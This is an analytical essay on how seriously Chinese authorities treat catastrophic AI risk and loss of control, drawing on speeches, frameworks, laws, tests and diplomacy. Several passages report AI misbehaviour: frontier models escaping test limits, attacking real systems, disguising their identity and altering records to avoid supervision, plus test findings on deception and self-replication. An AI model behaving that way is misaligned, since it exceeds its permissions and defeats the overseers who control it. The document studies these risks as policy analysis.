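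A few weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology who had been an AI researcher, attended Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China and 28 other parties signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials had another reason to sign, since they feared other countries would write the international rules without China.

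The Third Plenum's decision of July 2024 is better evidence, because the Central Committee wrote it mainly to instruct Chinese officials. In the official English version, the committee promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan thinks a more literal translation would be a call to establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system. He inferred that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, because the clause appears beside food safety, disaster relief and biological hazards.

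This is a reasonable inference, but the clause comes right after a call to strengthen cybersecurity, so the drafters may have been thinking of cyberattacks as much as epidemics. Official commentary in the following weeks was mixed. An explainer published with the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. An article in the *People's Daily* then called for research on "frontier safety technology" and for large general-purpose models that are safe and controllable. Sheehan suggested watching whether the government would set up an institution to test frontier models or give an existing one more power.

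### Xi in Shanghai

At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented China's plan for global AI governance. The next year, on July 17, 2026, Xi gave the main speech himself. According to Xinhua, he said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and repeated that AI must always remain under human control. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, much as Ding Xuexiang had compared safety to a car's brakes.

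Xi Jinping was now speaking publicly about loss of control, but the Chinese word, *shikong* (失控), can describe either a machine that resists its operators or a technology whose social effects are no longer under control. The Xinhua journalists who explained the speech gave biased algorithms, information bubbles and the abuse of personal data as examples of danger, but did not mention a system that resists shutdown. In its 2017 plan, the government had already promised the early warning that Xi asked for.

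Xi was also speaking to foreign delegates, and he asked them to oppose countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above everyone else's. But the theme also appeared in publications for a Chinese audience. Two days before the speech, *Qiushi* published a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always be a tool of people"). In December, Zhang Hongshi (2026) quoted Xi's speech in a *People's Daily* article, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, and drew on it to propose special monitoring for high-risk systems, records that auditors can check, and a human who can take over. The article listed loss of control over AI systems next to malicious misuse as a risk. Zhang heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, a provincial institute, and cannot order any of these measures, so the article mainly shows that Xi's phrases had given people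 lower down a reason to write about loss of control.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay on AI on September 13, 2026, in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration. Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, carried it the same evening. Chen called for a system to prevent and control AI's security risks. Chen's list has six of them, in this order:

| | Risk | Chen's examples |
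|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up confrontation |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | New American models make it easier to find software flaws and attack critical infrastructure |
| 3 | Espionage and leaks | Foreign spies use AI to collect data; Chinese users give sensitive information to foreign AI products |
| 4 | Technological monopoly | Some countries use export controls, industry standards and closed-source software to hold others back |
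| 5 | Strain on social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions, outdated laws |
| 6 | Changes in warfare | AI supports intelligence, decisions and targeting, as in the war on Iran |

None of the six dangers is loss of control. Chen comes closest when he warns that an outsider could take over open-source agent tools, which were popular in early 2026, and use them to control a user's device. He also mentions "black box" algorithms, but neither passage describes an AI system that pursues something its operators do not want. Foreign or hostile people cause most of the dangers on his list, and the passage on warfare is about which side will use AI best.

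Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen, the intelligence minister, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber without alleging that anyone had used them against China. Chen also left out China's own use of AI in offensive hacking.

The essay is still evidence against complete disbelief in catastrophic AI risk. Chen treated two recent models as a turning point in cyberattacks, so new evidence about what AI can do had changed his view of the danger. A cyberattack on power or water systems could kill many people, and using AI to carry one out is part of catastrophic AI risk. But he didn't conclude that China should scale back AI development. In Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he summarises Xi's policy as treating innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the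 "baseline requirement". Every developer must meet that baseline, but Chen doesn't say in his summary how high it is.

### A framework in three versions

Loss of control appears in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the Chinese authorities have now issued three times. A national committee on cybersecurity standards published the first version in September 2024. That version warned that AI could make it easier for non-experts to produce nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also described a future AI that acquires resources on its own, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig* (Colliander, 2026) pointed out that this scenario had been in China's safety documents for two years.

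In September 2025, the second version added preventing loss of control to the framework's basic principles. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe it as a roadmap for technical standards and see in it growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The third version came out in Jinan on September 14, 2026, the day after Chen's essay. According to Martin, it focuses on autonomous agents and "embodied" AI, such as robots, and names loss of control as a core risk.

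The Cyberspace Administration published both Chen's list and the framework, but they differ, probably because different people wrote them. Technical specialists worry about how a system behaves, while a spy chief worries about who is using it. The two concerns can also merge. Li Zhengwei (2026), in *人工智能时代更应绷紧网络安全之弦*, a commentary in *Guangming Daily*, uses the phrase "extreme loss-of-control risk" for an agent with wide permissions that somebody has turned to malicious use, so "loss of control" there means that the wrong person has control.

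The framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. But Chinese regulators can turn guidance into technical standards and use those standards to judge products. They already do this with chatbots, whose developers must meet a national standard on content before they can register. If regulators do the same with the framework's passages on loss of control, Chinese developers could one day have to pass a test for that risk.

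### What is binding?

China's binding rules on AI cover much more than they did in 2023, but none of the main ones requires developers to test for loss of control. The revised Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, added an Article 20 on AI. 未来网's *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”* (2026) calls this the first time that a law has turned the national AI strategy into institutional rules. Article 20 commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety regulation, but it sets no test for companies to pass.

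| Measure | Date | Binding? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on generative AI | 2023 | Yes | Public services; mainly content |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force January 2026 | Yes, but mainly on the state | Research, infrastructure, risk monitoring |
| Measures on human-like AI services | 2026 | Yes | Companion chatbots and similar products |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | 2024, revised 2025 and 2026 | No | Wide range of risks, including loss of control |
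| Company safety commitments | 2024 and 2025 | No | Testing and risk management for advanced models |

China's safeguards for AI agents are still limited. Sheehan described them in 2026 as an early extension of tools first built to control online content. The new framework discusses agents at length but is not binding. The 2023 rules may cover agents open to the public, but they deal mainly with forbidden content and exempt agents that a company tests in its own laboratory.

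新华每日电讯's *AI越界警示* (2026) is by Hu Naying, who helps run AI safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Hu writes that China still needs better evaluation methods for models in development, high-risk autonomous abilities and monitoring after release. The article recommends independent tests of highly autonomous models before release, new tests whenever a model gains more tools or permissions, and a system for reporting incidents. It was published in October 2026, so these measures were still proposals more than two years after the Third Plenum promised oversight.

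### An association without staff

Many observers expected the plenum's promise to lead to a Chinese version of the institutes that Britain and the United States set up to test frontier models. The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025 at the Paris summit where Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the association in detail.

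The Association's leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and its main public voice; Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, who gives it scientific standing; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Yao and Xue had already signed a 2023 paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction and asking large companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The Association's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

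In 2025, however, the Association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own, and a website in English but not in Chinese. Its Chinese name means "network", and it links existing bodies such as Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, which saved the government from having to choose between rival institutions. An official of the main planning agency confirmed that the government backs it, but AI Frontiers describes it as more a platform for talking to foreigners than a supervisor of Chinese companies.

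### Tests in Shanghai and Beijing

The Association's members do more than the Association itself. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Under the framework, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and restricted release. If it crosses a "red line", the developer should suspend its development or release.

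The researchers tested for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by AI. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and a few reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. For biological and chemical weapons, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. The results are over a year old and are weak evidence about current models, but the choice of tests shows which dangers a state-backed laboratory thought worth measuring. Several of the tests make sense only if researchers are worried about a system acting against its operators.

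Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the work as a sign that Chinese and Western tests were converging. The Shanghai researchers used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. But AI Frontiers judged China's safety research much less mature than America's. Sheehan had found a year earlier that most of it came from universities, while leading Chinese AI companies published relatively little.

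Several AI companies and research groups disclosed in 2026 that frontier models had broken out of the limits of a test, entered real systems, and in some cases disguised their identity or altered records to avoid supervision. CAICT then ran its own tests to try to reproduce the behaviour. Hu's article reports that, under particular test conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. Models that were blocked from reaching their goal sometimes widened the scope of their actions by themselves.

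Hu argues that behavior resembling deception can do harm with or without human-like intention. But Hu cautions that the incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control or that models are conscious, and that some tests were run without protections that the public versions have. Hu also explains why the usual safeguards fail. For example, an instruction not to go online does not block access the way disconnecting the network does.

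This is some of the best evidence of Chinese concern about loss of control, because CAICT, a state institute, checked the behaviour for itself and published a warning in a Chinese newspaper. But this kind of research required little sacrifice, since CAICT didn't have to delay a model to do it.

### Seventeen signatures and one absence

In May 2024 Zhipu, a leading developer of language models, became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and to withhold any model whose risk they could not keep below it. In December 2024 an industry alliance under CAICT released similar commitments with 17 Chinese signatories, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. The companies renewed them in July 2025 under the Association's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks.

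In 2025, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed in Seoul had fulfilled their commitments. Foreign companies' compliance was also uneven, but some had published the risk thresholds they had promised. DeepSeek, China's most celebrated developer, did not sign the renewed version.

DeepSeek gave no public reason for not signing the voluntary pledge, and a company can test its models carefully without signing one. But the authorities had already tightened their control over DeepSeek, and they could probably have got it to sign if they had cared much about the pledge. Its absence from the signatories is therefore mild evidence about officials' priorities as well as the company's.

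Chinese companies also publish the strongest open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. The state encourages this. On the day Chen's essay appeared, Caixin reported that Xi had made open-source AI one of five initiatives for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Martin notes that analysts see the strategy partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence standards abroad.

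The open-source releases are some evidence against the view that catastrophe is a high priority in Beijing. In 2025 the authorities warned in their own roadmap about the abuse of open-source models, yet the government kept promoting them. One defence is that these models are some months behind the best American ones, so a new release may add little to what criminals can already get, and defenders have had time to prepare. This defence works for software flaws that somebody has already fixed, but it is weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can fix people's vulnerability to disease in a few months.

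### Why Beijing refused to slow down

Rao reported that Beijing dismissed the American calls for a slowdown just as its security minister was warning about AI. Chinese officials and commentators have given several reasons, most immediately the suspicion that Amodei's proposal was meant to contain China. A country that is behind also gives up more in a freeze, because the leader keeps its lead.

Two months earlier in Shanghai, Xi had objected more broadly to countries that put their own security above that of others. Xinhua's journalists added that technical barriers increase the danger by widening the gap between rich and poor countries. Chen made the same complaint when he listed technological monopoly among AI's risks. On this view, American export controls are themselves a security threat, so an American proposal that keeps them in place cannot be a safety measure.

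These reasons are coherent, and a government seriously worried about AI might share them, but it would also have had good reason to make a counter-offer, such as an equal and verifiable slowdown in return for access to chips. The proposals China has promoted instead concern access and institutions, and would not slow anyone's frontier research. Li Qiang announced support for a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally in Shanghai, and China wants a larger role for the United Nations.

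The idea of slowing down was not forbidden either. Zeng Yi's "better slow than sorry" interview first appeared in the *People's Daily* (人民日报, 2026). Zeng also argued that the main method now used to make chatbots behave, in which people rate their answers, may well fail with a superintelligent system. He wanted an international body with the power to enforce its decisions. The Party's main newspaper printed this in February, so the government could have proposed a fair version of it in September.

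### Talks with Washington

The Chinese and US governments first met for talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026). The Center had kept unofficial talks going in the meantime, and has held 14 rounds with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019.

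After another summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a planned channel for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. As of early December 2026, the two countries have announced no joint rule on how to test AI models, when to release them or how fast to develop them.

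The incident channel may be the most useful part, because it could bring Beijing warnings that local officials cannot suppress. It is much less certain that Chinese officials would report their own incidents promptly, given what happened in Wuhan.

### Concern, diplomacy or fear of enemies?

This record has three possible explanations. Chinese leaders may be worried about catastrophic AI risk, including loss of control. They may be talking about safety to win influence abroad. Or they may be worried mainly about what hostile people could do with AI.

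| Evidence | Worry that includes loss of control | Diplomacy | Worry about hostile users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum clause | Fits | Awkward | Fits |
| Framework's passages on AI seizing control | Fits | Possible | Awkward |
| Tests for deception and self-replication | Fits | Possible | Awkward |
| Chen's six risks | Awkward | Possible | Fits |
| Association with no staff | Awkward | Fits | Awkward |
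| Promotion of open-weight models | Awkward | Fits | Depends on which users |
| Refusal to slow down | Possible | Possible | Fits |

Diplomacy explains the Association well and China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration fairly well. It also explains why Chinese leaders talk about safety and access for poorer countries in the same speeches, at a time when Washington has shown less interest in either. But it cannot explain why the Central Committee put AI safety into instructions for its own officials, or why a state institute tested models for unauthorised attacks and published the warning in Chinese, because a government interested only in its image would have had little use for that work at home.

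The fear of hostile users explains more. It appears in the 2023 initiative's passage on terrorists and in Chen's essay, and Chinese scholars who talk to Americans have made it a main subject. In March 2026 the Tsinghua center published a report on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, after discussing the problem with Brookings in Munich. The next month Yao and other Chinese and Western scientists met in London and warned that groups with limited skills could have some of a state's cyberattack methods within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). This fear also fits China's refusal to slow down, because leaders who expect enemies to use AI against them will want strong AI of their own.

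Open-weight models seem to contradict it, since terrorists can download them too. The contradiction is smaller if Chinese officials are mainly worried about foreign governments, which already have better models and would gain little from Chinese ones. Most of Chen's examples involve foreign governments. But the 2023 initiative and the Tsinghua report are about terrorists and criminals, and a government that put those dangers first would be more careful about what its companies publish.

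Officials wrote about an AI that copies itself and seizes control, and that danger became more prominent with each version of the framework. Neither diplomacy nor fear of enemies explains this. The simplest explanation is that different parts of the state have different worries. Scientists and technical officials take loss of control seriously, and since 2024 they have got it into official guidance and, by 2026, into Xi's speeches. The security services worry about enemies and political stability, while diplomats use both concerns to argue for a larger Chinese role. The leadership appears to accept that AI could do great harm, but so far it has given up very little of China's speed or power because of this concern.

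If this is right, China's first binding rule on loss of control will probably concern AI agents that outsiders could hijack. The intelligence services and the safety researchers would both support it, and Chinese companies could comply without slowing their work on more capable models.
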